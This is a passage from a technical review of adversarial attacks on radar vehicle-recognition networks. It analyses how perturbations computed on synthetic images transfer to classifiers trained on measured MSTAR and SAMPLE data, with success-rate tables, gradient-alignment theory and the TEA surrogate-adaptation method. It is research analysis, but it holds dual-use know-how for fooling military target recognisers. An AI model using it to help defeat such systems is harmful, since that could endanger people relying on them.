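- 33.32% for perturbations in the background
- 8.64% for perturbations in the shadow
- 4.88% for perturbations on the vehicle

Perturbing the vehicle and shadow together worked better than perturbing the vehicle alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that the vehicle contains the most information about its class, so a perturbation limited to it overfits to the surrogate. In one of their examples, a vehicle-only perturbation caused VGG16 to misclassify a 2S1 howitzer as a T62 tank, but AlexNet still classified it as a 2S1 with high confidence.

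The size of each region offers a simpler explanation. For small changes, the victim's loss rises by roughly

ΔL ≈ Σ δᵢgᵢ ≤ ε Σ |gᵢ|

where both sums run over the pixels that the attacker may change, δᵢ is the change to pixel i, and gᵢ is the victim's gradient at that pixel. A larger region adds more terms to the sum. The background covers most of a typical MSTAR image and the vehicle only a small part, so background perturbations could do more damage even if each background pixel mattered less. Kim and colleagues describe no test that gave each region the same number of altered pixels, which would separate the two explanations.

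The averages also combine attacks with very different results. For FGSM and PGD, which use a fixed budget, altering the whole image beat altering only the vehicle by 61.05 points. For Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the difference was 2.23 points, and transfer was poor whether the whole image or only the vehicle was altered. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of steps in these two attacks, which they think increases overfitting. The attacks' goals may matter more, because Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are designed to find the smallest change that fools the surrogate. They therefore tend to stop just past its decision boundary, and a victim with a slightly different boundary may not be fooled.

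The background result could also come from the clutter in MSTAR, which Shaya showed is predictive of the vehicle's class. If the surrogate and the victim both learned to use this clutter, a perturbation that disrupts it would transfer well between them. A surrogate trained on simulated ground would not learn the same cue, so synthetic images may help an attacker least in the background, where M2M transfer is best.

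*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) exploits networks' reliance on the background. The attack smoothly stretches and shifts the image rather than adding a value to each pixel, and it allows larger movements in the background than on the vehicle. The surrogate's gradient determines the direction of each movement.

The five networks tested recognised between 96.22% and 99.65% of MSTAR's test images before the attack. When the attacker had full access to the victim, warping fooled it on an average of 78.35% of the images it had previously recognised, compared with 74.26% for PGD. When the attacker used a different network as the surrogate, the victims' accuracy still fell by an average of 73.33 percentage points. The attack lost unusually little of its effect in transfer, which suggests that it distorts features that all five networks learned from MSTAR. A comparison with random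 warps of the same size would show how much of the damage depends on the surrogate's gradient and how much comes from distorting the image at all. The paper plots transfer only for its own attack, so its results don't show whether warping transfers better than PGD.

### What these success rates leave out

Even within MSTAR, the studies measure success differently. Du and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after an untargeted attack. Zhang and colleagues' attack success rate excludes images that the victim had already misclassified. Kim and colleagues select 100 altered images per class that fool the surrogate and test only those on the victims. Because this excludes images that failed to fool the surrogate, their figures are not the success rate an attacker would get over the whole test set.

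A more important limitation is that the surrogate and victim have a lot in common. The table compares the usual M2M design with an experiment on two separately collected measured datasets and an S2M experiment on SAMPLE.

| | M2M within MSTAR | Between two measured datasets | S2M on SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Same set | Different measured sets | Synthetic for the surrogate, measured for the victim |
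| Radar and image processing | Same | Usually different | Simulation copies the real settings |
| Individual vehicles | Same | Usually different | 3D models copy the real vehicles |
| Ground | Same | Different | Simulated for the surrogate, real for the victim |
| Class labels | Same | Must overlap | Same |
| Image used to compute the perturbation | The victim's measured test image | Depends on the design | Synthetic partner of the test image |

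The M2M design is a reasonable way to study the effect of architecture because it keeps everything else the same. It also shows how vulnerable a system is if its training data leak but its weights stay secret. It cannot show how well an attack would work without those data, because the surrogate has learned the victim's vehicles, ground and sensor characteristics from them.

Papers often call these attacks "black-box", which can hide how much the attacker knows. Kim and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as someone who trains a surrogate on the victim's inputs and outputs, but in their experiment they train both the surrogate and the victims on MSTAR. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability With Intermediate Layer Feature Attack* that existing attacks on SAR systems require access to the network's structure, parameters and training data, which real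 attackers often lack.

High M2M success rates therefore do not imply that S2M attacks will work. Low rates are more informative, because a method that transfers poorly when surrogate and victim share almost everything will probably not do better when the attacker also lacks measured data. How the methods compare may also differ between M2M and S2M. For example, a generator such as TAN could overfit to simulated images, while a method that varies the speckle could benefit from ignoring a detail that simulators cannot reproduce.

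### Transfer between separately collected datasets

An experiment with two measured datasets would be an intermediate case between ordinary M2M and S2M. The surrogate would train on real radar images, but from a different radar, site and set of vehicles than the victim's. If attacks transferred poorly, this would show that real images alone are not enough for good transfer, and that the usual M2M success depends partly on training the surrogate on the victim's own dataset.

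Very little evidence exists on transfer between measured datasets for vehicle recognition. Kim, Lin, Du and Zhang all trained their surrogates and victims on MSTAR. Su and colleagues used both MSTAR and MiniSAR, another set of radar images, but their average of 8.96% covers different ensembles and classification networks and does not measure transfer from one dataset to the other. SAMPLE's measured images would not provide an independent second dataset for MSTAR, because they come from the same measurement programme.

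Transfer between two measured datasets is hard to test because both need the same vehicle classes and their images do not form pairs. A researcher could train the surrogate on one dataset and compute the perturbation on the victim's test image from the other, but the attacker would then need access to that test image. To avoid this, the researcher would have to compute the perturbation on an image from the surrogate's dataset and apply it to an image of a different vehicle at a slightly different angle and position. SAMPLE allows the equivalent S2M test because it pairs each synthetic image with an aligned measured one.

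Ship detection is better suited to tests across datasets because several public collections, including SSDD, SAR-Ship and AIR-SARShip, label the same broad kind of object. But transfer between ship datasets would be weak evidence about vehicle recognition, because a detector only has to find ships, often against relatively dark water, while a vehicle classifier has to distinguish one armoured vehicle from another by a few bright points.

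MSTAR would allow a smaller test, since it contains several individual T72s and BMP2s. Researchers could train the surrogate on one tank and the victim on another, keeping the radar and processing the same. Scalian's networks recognised other tanks of the same type less well than the one they had trained on, so changing only the individual vehicle might noticeably reduce transfer.

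## Paired experiments: synthetic and measured surrogates compared

SAMPLE contains a measured and a synthetic image of every view, so researchers can train an attacker's surrogate on either kind while keeping the vehicles, views and victim models the same. Peng and colleagues made this comparison in 2024. Using PGD and a ResNet-18 surrogate, the attack fooled the victims on an average of 51.87% of measured images when the surrogate was trained on measured images, and 24.97% when it was trained on synthetic ones. Having only synthetic images therefore roughly halved the attacker's average success rate. For individual victims, the reduction ranged from nothing to almost nine tenths.

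### How the experiment worked

Peng and colleagues trained eleven victim networks on SAMPLE's measured images. The smallest, AConvNet, was designed for SAR and has about 118,000 parameters, while the largest, VGG-16, has 134 million. Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer use attention, and the other nine are convolutional. Each network was trained for 50 epochs without data augmentation.

According to Camus and colleagues, SAMPLE is usually split into 806 pairs for training, at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees, and 539 pairs for testing, at 17 degrees. Peng and colleagues trained on all 1,345 because the dataset is so small, leaving none for testing. The victim models' near-perfect accuracy on measured images is therefore accuracy on their training images.

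For the synthetic-to-measured (S2M) attack, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on only the synthetic images. For the measured-to-measured (M2M) attack, they used the victim ResNet-18 as the surrogate against the other ten victims. They repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that is also a victim, and with ResNet-34, which is not.

For each S2M test, the researchers added the perturbations from all 1,345 synthetic images to their measured partners, at a budget of 16/255, and counted the victim's errors. An M2M attacker works directly on the measured image, so the gap of 27 percentage points combines the effects of the surrogate's training images and the image used to compute its gradient. Two further tests would separate these effects. One would compute the synthetic surrogate's gradient on the measured image, and the other would compute the measured surrogate's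 gradient on the synthetic image.

### Results for six attacks

Peng and colleagues compared the two ResNet-18 surrogates under six attack algorithms. The table shows average success rates against the victims.

| Attack | How it builds the perturbation | M2M | S2M | Share of M2M success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradient steps on each image | 51.87% | 24.97% | 52% |
| Translation-invariant attack (TI) | Gradient steps meant to survive small shifts of the image | 78.67% | 42.50% | 46% |
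| Cross-domain attack (CDA) | A trained generator that raises the surrogate's loss | 79.53% | 39.50% | 50% |
| Beyond ImageNet attack (BIA) | A trained generator that disrupts the surrogate's internal features | 79.01% | 41.09% | 48% |
| Dominant-feature attack (DF-UA) | One pattern for all images, chosen to raise the surrogate's loss | 47.48% | 28.15% | 41% |
| Cosine-similarity attack (CS-UA) | One pattern for all images, chosen to change the surrogate's outputs | 47.99% | 25.69% | 46% |

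Every attack lost between 41% and 52% of its success, so the gap is not limited to PGD. TI, CDA and BIA did best in both settings.

TI beat PGD in S2M, and by even more in M2M, where the perturbation and the image line up exactly. TI's tolerance of small shifts therefore cannot fully explain its advantage, but it may help in S2M because a simulator puts some of a vehicle's bright points slightly out of place.

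The choice of algorithm and surrogate mattered about as much as access to measured images. TI averaged 52.61% with a synthetic ConvNeXt surrogate, slightly more than PGD achieved with the measured ResNet-18. Testing a recogniser with PGD and a single synthetic surrogate could therefore seriously underestimate its vulnerability to attack.

The perturbation budget also has a large effect. With TI and a synthetic ResNet-34 surrogate, average success rose from 27.41% at 16/255 to 54.52% at 24/255, so an S2M success rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

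### The random-noise control

Peng and colleagues also added random noise to the measured images to check whether any change of this size would confuse the victim models. The average error rate was 0.13% with uniform noise and 0.02% with Gaussian noise. All the errors under Gaussian noise came from EfficientNet, which misclassified 0.22% of images. It misclassified the same share of clean images, so the Gaussian noise apparently caused no additional mistakes.

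This shows that the victims do not fail under every small change, but it only weakly tests whether the perturbation must suit the particular image. Independent noise in each pixel tends to cancel out when a network's filters combine neighbouring pixels, while an attack produces patterns to which those filters respond. The uniform noise may also have been weaker than the attack. If its values were spread evenly between −ε and +ε, its root-mean-square size was ε/√3, which is 58% of the root-mean-square size of a perturbation with every pixel at the limit.

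A stricter control would add each perturbation to the wrong measured image, for example by adding a perturbation computed for a T72 tank to an image of an M35 truck. If the success rate barely fell, the attack would depend little on the match between the synthetic and measured images.

DF-UA adds the same pattern to every image, so it cannot exploit the details of any one pair, yet its S2M success rate was 28.15%, compared with 24.97% for PGD. In M2M the order was reversed, with 47.48% for DF-UA and 51.87% for PGD. Fitting the perturbation to each image thus seems to have helped only when the attacker had the measured image. The comparison is not entirely fair to PGD, however, because PGD took only ten steps per image, while DF-UA refined its pattern over 20 passes through the whole dataset.

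### Differences between victims

The next table gives PGD's success rate against each victim. Figures in brackets are white-box results, where the surrogate and the victim are the same network. Peng and colleagues exclude these from their averages.

| Victim | ResNet-18 M2M | ResNet-18 S2M | ResNet-34 M2M | ResNet-34 S2M | ConvNeXt M2M | ConvNeXt S2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 51.52% | 22.08% | 40.22% | 8.62% | 30.63% | 25.20% |
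| ShuffleNetV2 | 53.09% | 18.59% | 49.07% | 6.02% | 47.96% | 24.24% |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.32% | 11.30% | 48.62% | 7.58% | 49.59% | 17.17% |
| RegNet | 57.03% | 18.07% | 56.28% | 6.10% | 49.59% | 22.30% |
| EfficientNet | 60.15% | 17.32% | 52.64% | 12.49% | 79.33% | 35.54% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.86% | 39.18% | 52.79% | 39.26% | 42.45% | 27.36% |
| ResNet-18 | (99.63%) | 19.93% | 55.32% | 7.14% | 33.09% | 14.57% |
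| Swin Transformer | 28.62% | 29.59% | 30.78% | 22.16% | 100.00% | 81.04% |
| ConvNeXt | 42.01% | 44.31% | 48.33% | 42.68% | (99.85%) | 81.56% |
| Vision Transformer | 60.45% | 32.86% | 62.83% | 24.61% | 59.03% | 58.29% |
| VGG-16 | 48.70% | 21.49% | 48.40% | 17.25% | 41.86% | 41.93% |
| Published average | 51.87% | 24.97% | 49.57% | 17.63% | 53.35% | 39.02% |

With ResNet-18 surrogates, the S2M attack beat the M2M attack against two victims, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, but by only 13 and 31 images out of 1,345. Even if all the images were independent, each success rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and retraining the networks could change it further. With ResNet-34 surrogates, S2M did not beat M2M against either victim. The ResNet-18 results are therefore poor evidence that synthetic images make a better surrogate against these victims. They owe as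 much to the weakness of the measured ResNet-18, which had its two lowest success rates against these victims, as to the strength of the synthetic one.

The synthetic ConvNeXt fooled Swin Transformer on 81.04% of images, but it fooled seven of the other victims, all convolutional, on only 14.57% to 35.54%. Shared design probably explains much of this difference, because ConvNeXt's designers modernised a ResNet by borrowing features from Swin Transformer. The M2M results also suggest that the two networks respond to similar patterns, because the measured ConvNeXt's perturbations fooled Swin Transformer on every image and ConvNeXt itself on 99.85%.

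For some pairs of networks, training the surrogate on synthetic instead of measured images hardly changed the attack's success rate. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, the M2M and S2M results differed by less than one percentage point against Vision Transformer and by a single image against VGG-16. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, however, success against RegNet fell from 56.28% in M2M to 6.10% in S2M.

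Of the three synthetic surrogates, ConvNeXt was the most successful attacker but recognised the fewest measured images. Its accuracy on them was 45.58%, compared with 58.29% for ResNet-34 and 66.47% for ResNet-18. Three networks are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that an attacker could choose badly by picking the surrogate with the highest accuracy.

### Correcting the averages

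The published M2M and S2M averages for ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt cover different sets of victims. The M2M average excludes the network used as the surrogate, because attacking it is a white-box test, and so covers ten victims. The S2M average covers all eleven, because the synthetic surrogate and the victim of the same architecture have different weights. Both choices are reasonable, but a fair comparison needs the same victims in both averages.

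Removing the same victim from the S2M average gives:

ResNet-18: (11 × 24.97 − 19.93) / 10 ≈ 25.5%

ConvNeXt: (11 × 39.02 − 81.56) / 10 ≈ 34.8%

The correction narrows the gap for ResNet-18 from 26.9 points to 26.4. It widens the gap for ConvNeXt from 14.3 points to 18.6, because the excluded victim was the one that the synthetic ConvNeXt fooled most often. ResNet-34 was not a victim, so both its averages cover all eleven networks and need no correction. Its gap is the largest of the three, at 31.9 points.

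Even the corrected ConvNeXt average depends heavily on one victim model, Swin Transformer. Without it, ConvNeXt's S2M success rate falls to 29.6% and its M2M success rate to 48.2%.

The surrogates can be compared with one another only on the nine victims that appear in all six averages. Over these nine, M2M success was 53.0% for ResNet-18, 49.1% for ResNet-34 and 55.6% for ConvNeXt. S2M success was 23.4%, 16.0% and 37.0% respectively. The gap between the best and worst surrogate architectures was therefore 6.5 percentage points for an attacker with measured images and 21 points for one with only synthetic images.

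The PGD row in the comparison of six attacks has the same mismatch, because its M2M figure is the average over ten victims. Peng and colleagues do not report results by victim for the other five attacks, so those averages cannot be corrected in this way.

Another solution would be to train a second ResNet-18 and a second ConvNeXt on the measured images from new random starting weights, and use these as the M2M surrogates. Both averages could then include all eleven victims. This would also show how much an attacker gains from guessing the victim's architecture without having its weights.

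### How the design could bias the gap

The researchers attacked the victim networks on images those networks had been trained on. Networks usually classify their training images with more confidence than new ones, and a confident classification is often harder to overturn. Both success rates could therefore be lower than they would be on new images. The effect on the gap between the two rates is hard to predict.

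The M2M surrogates were also trained on those measured images. A surrogate and a victim may fit the peculiarities of the same 1,345 images in similar ways, which would help perturbations transfer between them. The S2M surrogates were not trained on the measured images, so they could not benefit in this way. This difference probably makes the gap look larger than it would be for an attacker who had other measured images of the same vehicles. A test on SAMPLE's usual split, with the 539 pairs at 17 degrees kept out of all training, would remove the M2M surrogates' advantage.

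The S2M surrogates also computed their perturbations on their own training images. This is not an unfair advantage, because a real attacker creates the synthetic images and can use them both to train the surrogate and to compute the perturbations.

The small dataset could widen or narrow the gap. With so few images per class, networks may learn different cues, which would reduce transfer overall. But each class contains only one physical vehicle, so the measured images may include accidental cues, such as a dent or the soil beneath the vehicle, that identify the class within this dataset. The M2M surrogates could learn those cues from the measured images, but the S2M surrogates could learn them only if the simulation reproduced them, which would widen the gap.

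SAMPLE's exact pairing helps the S2M attacker. An attacker with a less accurate 3D model, or a poor estimate of the viewing angle, would put parts of the perturbation in the wrong place. The M2M attacker in this experiment avoids misalignment because it works on the same image it alters, so less exact pairing would probably widen the gap between the two. Errors in individual pairs would affect a universal pattern less, although it too was computed on images with the vehicle in a consistent position.

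All the networks also used the same preprocessing and nearly the same training procedure. A real attacker would have to guess both, and a wrong guess could reduce M2M and S2M success alike.

The pairing and the shared training images thus have opposite effects on the gap, and nobody has measured the size of either effect. The result of about one half is best read as the loss in transfer from using simulated images on SAMPLE with a ResNet-18 surrogate. In a later variation, Peng and colleagues trained the surrogates and victims on separate random subsets of the data, and S2M transfer fell.

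### Tests on other data

In *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022), members of the same group had already used surrogates trained on simulated images to attack victims trained on measured ones. They trained eight network architectures on SARSIM, a public set of simulated vehicle images, and used them to attack the same eight architectures trained on MSTAR. They computed universal perturbations and added them to 1,000 MSTAR test images. At a budget of 16/255, one perturbation changed the classification of 64.6% of the images on average across the eight victims.

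This experiment lacked two advantages that SAMPLE gives the attacker. Its simulated and measured images were not paired, and the simulated vehicles did not match MSTAR's one for one, because the researchers chose ten objects from SARSIM's seven vehicle types, while MSTAR's test has ten types. The high success rate suggests that an attacker does not always need an exact simulation of the vehicle in the image.

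The victims and images differed from those in the SAMPLE experiment, so the comparison does not show that attacks work better without pairing. The researchers also cropped the images to 88 by 88 pixels, which left more ground around the vehicle. The 64.6% appears to describe a particularly successful perturbation, which an attacker could not have identified in advance without access to the victims. One of the algorithms they tried, DeepFool-UAP, failed to transfer from the simulated dataset to the measured one.

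The perturbations also affected some vehicles far more than others. They mostly pushed the victim models' predictions towards a few classes, so vehicles in those classes were usually still labelled correctly. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well such a perturbation would protect a particular vehicle.

Wan and colleagues later used simulated images to train a small generator that alters an image in a single step. They tested it on five SAR datasets of ground vehicles, ships and scenes, and report that it outperformed 13 other attacks. On MSTAR, it improved the success rate across data domains by 43.74% to 48.88%. This is evidence from outside SAMPLE that simulated images can support an attack, but the improvement is relative to other attacks, so it does not measure how much an attack's success drops when the attacker has no measured images.

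In *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025), a separate group at Northwestern Polytechnical University also reports better S2M transfer, in this case from an improved surrogate.

None of these studies repeats Peng and colleagues' paired comparison on another dataset. They have released their code and trained networks, and warn that random seeds will make reruns differ slightly from the published figures. Others can use these to check the calculations, but a rerun would still use the same ten vehicles and the same radar. An independent test would need measured images from another radar, with a matching synthetic image for each.

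## Gradient analysis: why a perturbation computed on a synthetic image can transfer

Peng and colleagues found that perturbations from synthetic surrogates fooled the victim models far more often than random noise did. A partial explanation is that a small perturbation raises the victim's loss if it points in roughly the same direction as the victim's gradient, and a network trained on simulated vehicles can have a gradient that partly shares that direction.

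### How the victim's loss changes

As before, f is the victim, g the surrogate, m a measured image, s its synthetic partner and y the correct class. Let v = ∇ₓL(f(m), y) be the victim's gradient on the measured image. For a small perturbation δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(f(m + δ), y) ≈ L(f(m), y) + Σ vᵢδᵢ

The sum is the dot product of v and δ. Each pixel adds to the victim's loss if v and δ have the same sign there, and subtracts from it if their signs are opposite.

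An S2M attacker does not know v and uses u = ∇ₓL(g(s), y), the surrogate's gradient on the synthetic image. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss most, to first order, is δ = ε · sign(u). The victim's loss then changes by

ΔL ≈ ε Σ vᵢ sign(uᵢ) ≤ ε Σ |vᵢ|

The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve by using the signs of v itself.

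This derivation follows *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which computes both gradients on the same image, although the algebra also holds for two different images. The paper also considers a budget on the perturbation's overall length, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The best perturbation is then u rescaled to length ε, and it raises the victim's loss by ε‖v‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and v. Under this budget, cos θ, known as the gradient alignment, equals the fraction of the white-box loss increase that the transfer attack achieves. It is only an approximate guide for the per-pixel budget used in the SAR experiments.

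### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four pixels and a budget of ε = 0.05.

| Pixel | Victim's gradient | Surrogate's gradient | Perturbation | Effect on victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | | +0.20 |

The surrogate has the wrong sign at the third pixel. A white-box attacker would have brightened that pixel and raised the loss by 0.40 in total, so the transfer attack achieves half of the possible increase. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is

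cos θ = (3 + 2 − 2 + 2) / (√18 × √7) ≈ 0.45

which is close to one half but not equal to it. The two can differ much more. If the surrogate's gradient at the third pixel were −0.01 instead of −1, the cosine would rise to 0.67, while the perturbation and its effect would stay exactly the same.

A loss increase of 0.20 would not fool a confident victim. It would lower a probability of 0.99 for the correct class to about 0.81. Weak alignment can still do damage on real images because they have many more pixels over which small effects can add up. SAMPLE images have 4,096 pixels after cropping. If the victim's gradient values followed a normal distribution, random signs would have no effect on the loss on average, and the white-box increase would be about 51 times the standard deviation of the random signs' effect. A surrogate that achieved only a tenth of the white-box increase would still move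 the loss about five times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size.

### The data part and the model part

The mismatch between u and v has two sources. Let w = ∇ₓL(g(m), y) be the surrogate's gradient on the measured image. Then

u − v = (u − w) + (w − v)

Peng and colleagues split the mismatch into two parts and base their estimator of S2M transfer on this split. The data part, u − w, comes from giving the surrogate a synthetic image instead of a measured one. The model part, w − v, comes from using the surrogate instead of the victim on the same measured image.

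The surrogate's training images determine its weights, so their influence falls in the model part of this equation. An M2M attacker computes the gradient on the measured image itself, so the data part disappears. The M2M surrogate was also trained on measured images, which removes most of the remaining difference due to data. The difference that remains comes mainly from architecture, random starting weights and the details of training.

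Moderate errors in both parts can combine into a large one. Suppose u and w have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and so do w and v. Each angle is then 60 degrees, and the angle between u and v could be anything from 0 to 120 degrees. In a space of thousands of pixels, unrelated errors tend to be almost perpendicular, in which case the cosines roughly multiply and the cosine similarity between u and v is about 0.25.

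The size of the data part depends on the surrogate as well as on the simulator. If the surrogate's gradient never changes by more than β times the distance between two images, then

‖u − w‖₂ ≤ β‖s − m‖₂

A surrogate with a small β is called smooth. A better simulation brings s closer to m, and a smoother surrogate limits how much the gradient can change over that distance. The effect on the perturbation's direction depends on the size of this change relative to the gradient's length.

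### Alignment measured on SAMPLE

Peng and colleagues measured the overall alignment for two synthetic surrogates, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt. For each of SAMPLE's 1,345 image pairs, they used PGD to find the surrogate's direction on the synthetic image and each victim's direction on the measured one, then averaged the cosine similarity over the eleven victims. The average was weakly positive for most pairs and negative for some. They consider this alignment too weak to make an attack effective by itself but strong enough to build on.

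They attribute the similarity to the physical structure that the two images share. That is plausible, but the measurement does not separate this cause from others. All SAMPLE images also have a vehicle at the center, which could align gradients even between images of different vehicles. The success of universal patterns suggests that some of the alignment is common to the whole dataset. Computing the same cosines for deliberately mismatched pairs would show how much of it is.

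When alignment is negative, the perturbation should, to first order, lower the victim's loss and make the victim more confident in the correct class. Peng and colleagues expect that fooling the victim on such a pair would require a much larger budget.

An attack can also fail when alignment is positive. Most pairs had positive alignment, but PGD with the synthetic ResNet-18 fooled the victims on only about a quarter of images. To succeed, the perturbation must raise the loss enough for another class to score higher than the correct one, and the required increase depends on the image and the victim.

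Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment "only a relative measure" of transfer because, at the same angle between gradients, a victim model with a longer gradient has a larger increase in loss. They add that gradient lengths are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, which makes it hard to rank eleven different architectures by gradient length.

Their experiments support alignment as a predictor. They trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for each victim and a separate 5,900 for each surrogate. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had a significantly higher ratio of transfer error to white-box error. Tests on Android malware confirmed the main findings. In both cases, however, the surrogate's data came from the same source as the victim's, so the experiments tested the effect of a mismatch between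 models but not between data sources.

### Where the first-order account fails

The Taylor expansion uses the slope of the loss at the original image, which can poorly predict the loss further away. With two classes, the sensitivity of the cross-entropy loss to the network's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor rises from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.5 at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, so the loss becomes fifty times as sensitive. Peng and colleagues' victim models were probably very confident, since they were tested on their training images. If so, the initial gradient would greatly underestimate how much the loss can rise, even if its direction is useful.

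Larger budgets make curvature more important. The next term in the expansion is ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the input changes. Raising the budget from 16/255 to 24/255 multiplies the first-order term by 1.5 and the second-order term by 2.25. Small changes to each pixel also add up across the image. A change of 16/255 in all 4,096 pixels has a length of about 4, on a scale where changing one pixel from black to white has length 1. Demontis and colleagues note that the linear approximation can still hold for large perturbations if the model has little curvature, for instance because its training strongly penalised complexity.

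Even if the loss were perfectly linear, success rates would not be proportional to the budget, because an attack succeeds only when it crosses a threshold. This may be why the translation-invariant attack with a synthetic ResNet-34 succeeded about twice as often when its budget increased by 50%.

PGD computes a new gradient at each of its ten steps, and the alignment of u and v describes only the first step. Later steps follow the surrogate's loss surface around the perturbed synthetic image, and they can climb a narrow peak that the victim's loss surface lacks. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), perturbations from flatter peaks tend to transfer better, but PGD is not specifically designed to find them.

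Curvature can also help a transfer attack. Demontis and colleagues note that transfer attacks sometimes do better than a white-box attack on the same victim, which is impossible to first order. This happens, they explain, because a smoother surrogate can lead the search past a local maximum where the white-box attack gets stuck.

### Theoretical bounds on transfer

A bound can allow for curvature by assuming a limit on it. *TRS* (2021), a study of how to make groups of networks harder to attack, proves a lower and an upper bound on the probability P that an attack transfers. For a targeted attack, transfer means that both networks classify an image correctly and that the same altered image makes both choose the attacker's class. The lower bound is

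P ≥ (1 − α) − (η_sur + η_vic) − [ε(1 + α) + c_sur(1 − α)] / (ε + c_vic) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε + c_vic)] · √(2 − 2S)

Here 1 − α is the attack's minimum success rate on the surrogate, ε limits the perturbation's length, and η_sur and η_vic are the two networks' error rates on unaltered images. S is the lowest cosine similarity between the networks' gradients across all images and labels. Both networks must be smooth, with the same constant β.

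c_sur and c_vic measure the change in loss relative to the gradient's length. For each image, let a be the loss of the predicted class after the attack minus the loss of the target class before it, and let n be the length of the gradient. Then c_sur is the largest value of (a + βε²/2)/n for the surrogate, and c_vic is the smallest value of (a − βε²/2)/n for the victim. As S rises, the last term of the bound shrinks and the guaranteed rate of transfer increases.

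The upper bound is

P ≤ (ξ_sur + ξ_vic) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²)

where ξ_sur and ξ_vic are the networks' average losses, B is the greatest length of either network's gradient, S_max is the highest cosine similarity, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network gives the target class on an unaltered image. This bound holds only if ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

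Smoothness appears in both bounds because dissimilar gradients alone do not prevent transfer. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries very close together. *TRS* supports this with an experiment on handwritten digits, in which PGD reduced the accuracy of a group of networks trained only for dissimilar gradients to 0.0%. A group trained for both dissimilar gradients and smoothness kept 93.0% accuracy.

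In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) replace the single constant β with the curvature near actual data, a tighter measure of smoothness. They study how a surrogate's training affects both its smoothness and its alignment. Adversarial training with a small budget makes a surrogate much smoother and reduces its alignment only slightly, and transfer improves. With a large budget, smoothness stops improving while alignment keeps falling, and transfer gets worse.

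One suggested explanation for the fall in alignment is that the altered training images no longer follow the distribution on which the victim trained. Results for label smoothing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fit this explanation. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother but less aligned with the victims. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the stronger of two published settings reduced average attack success against four victims from 93.8% to 69.0%. If the explanation is right, training on synthetic radar images should also reduce alignment, though experiments on photographs cannot show by how much.

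### Do the bounds predict success rates?

The lower bound gives no useful guarantee even in the easiest case, where the surrogate and the victim are the same accurate network. Every perturbation that fools one then fools the other, S equals 1, and the square root is zero. Because c_sur is a maximum and c_vic is the minimum of a smaller quantity over the same images, c_sur cannot be less than c_vic. If ε + c_vic is positive, the first fraction in the bound is therefore at least 1 − α. Subtracting it from the leading 1 − α leaves a guaranteed rate of zero or less, although the actual rate is close to 1 − α.

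The upper bound probably does not apply at the budget of the SAMPLE experiments. If the gradient's norm is at most B, the loss can change by at most εB. If a white-box attack can lower the target class's loss by ℓ_min on even one image, then εB is at least ℓ_min and the denominator is negative. White-box PGD fooled the measured ResNet-18 on almost every image, so changes in loss of that size are very likely.

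The theorems also concern a different quantity from the S2M success rate, because they include only images that the surrogate classifies correctly before the attack. The ConvNeXt trained on synthetic images classified 45.58% of measured images correctly, so its transfer rate under this definition could not exceed 45.58% against any victim. Its attack success rate against Swin Transformer, however, was 81.04%. A bound for S2M would have to include images that the surrogate misclassifies and treat the synthetic image used to compute the perturbation and the measured image it is added to as separate inputs.

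## Adapting the surrogate without measured data

A synthetic-to-measured (S2M) attacker needs a surrogate whose gradient on a synthetic image points in much the same direction as the victim's gradient on the measured one. The attacker cannot check this alignment without the victim or the measured image. In their transferability estimation attack (TEA), Peng and colleagues estimate the alignment using only the surrogate and its synthetic images, and they use the estimate to modify the surrogate before the attack.

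With PGD, TEA raised the average attack success rate of a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on synthetic images from 24.97% to 47.36%. A ResNet-18 trained on measured images reached 51.87%, so TEA seems to close most of the gap caused by having no measured images. With stronger attack algorithms, however, the surrogate trained on measured images still has a much higher success rate.

### Estimating transfer from synthetic images

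As before, s is a synthetic image, y its class and L the loss. Let g₀ be the surrogate as first trained and g a modified version of it. TEA adds Gaussian noise n to the synthetic image and uses the noisy copy in place of the missing measured image. It then computes two cosine similarities between gradients:

C_noise = cos( ∇ₓL(g(s + n), y), ∇ₓL(g(s), y) )

C_orig = cos( ∇ₓL(g(s), y), ∇ₓL(g₀(s), y) )

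The estimate of transfer is their average:

T = ½ (C_noise + C_orig)

C_noise is high if the modified surrogate's gradient keeps its direction when noise changes the image. It is a proxy for the data part of the gradient mismatch. C_orig is high if the modified surrogate's gradient stays close to the original surrogate's.

C_noise would be insufficient by itself, because a network's gradient can be very stable but have little to do with the vehicle. Peng and colleagues add C_orig to prevent this. The original surrogate's gradient is already slightly aligned with the victim's, and a modified surrogate that stays close to the original should keep some of that alignment. They weight the two similarities equally because tuning the ratio would require the victim or the measured images.

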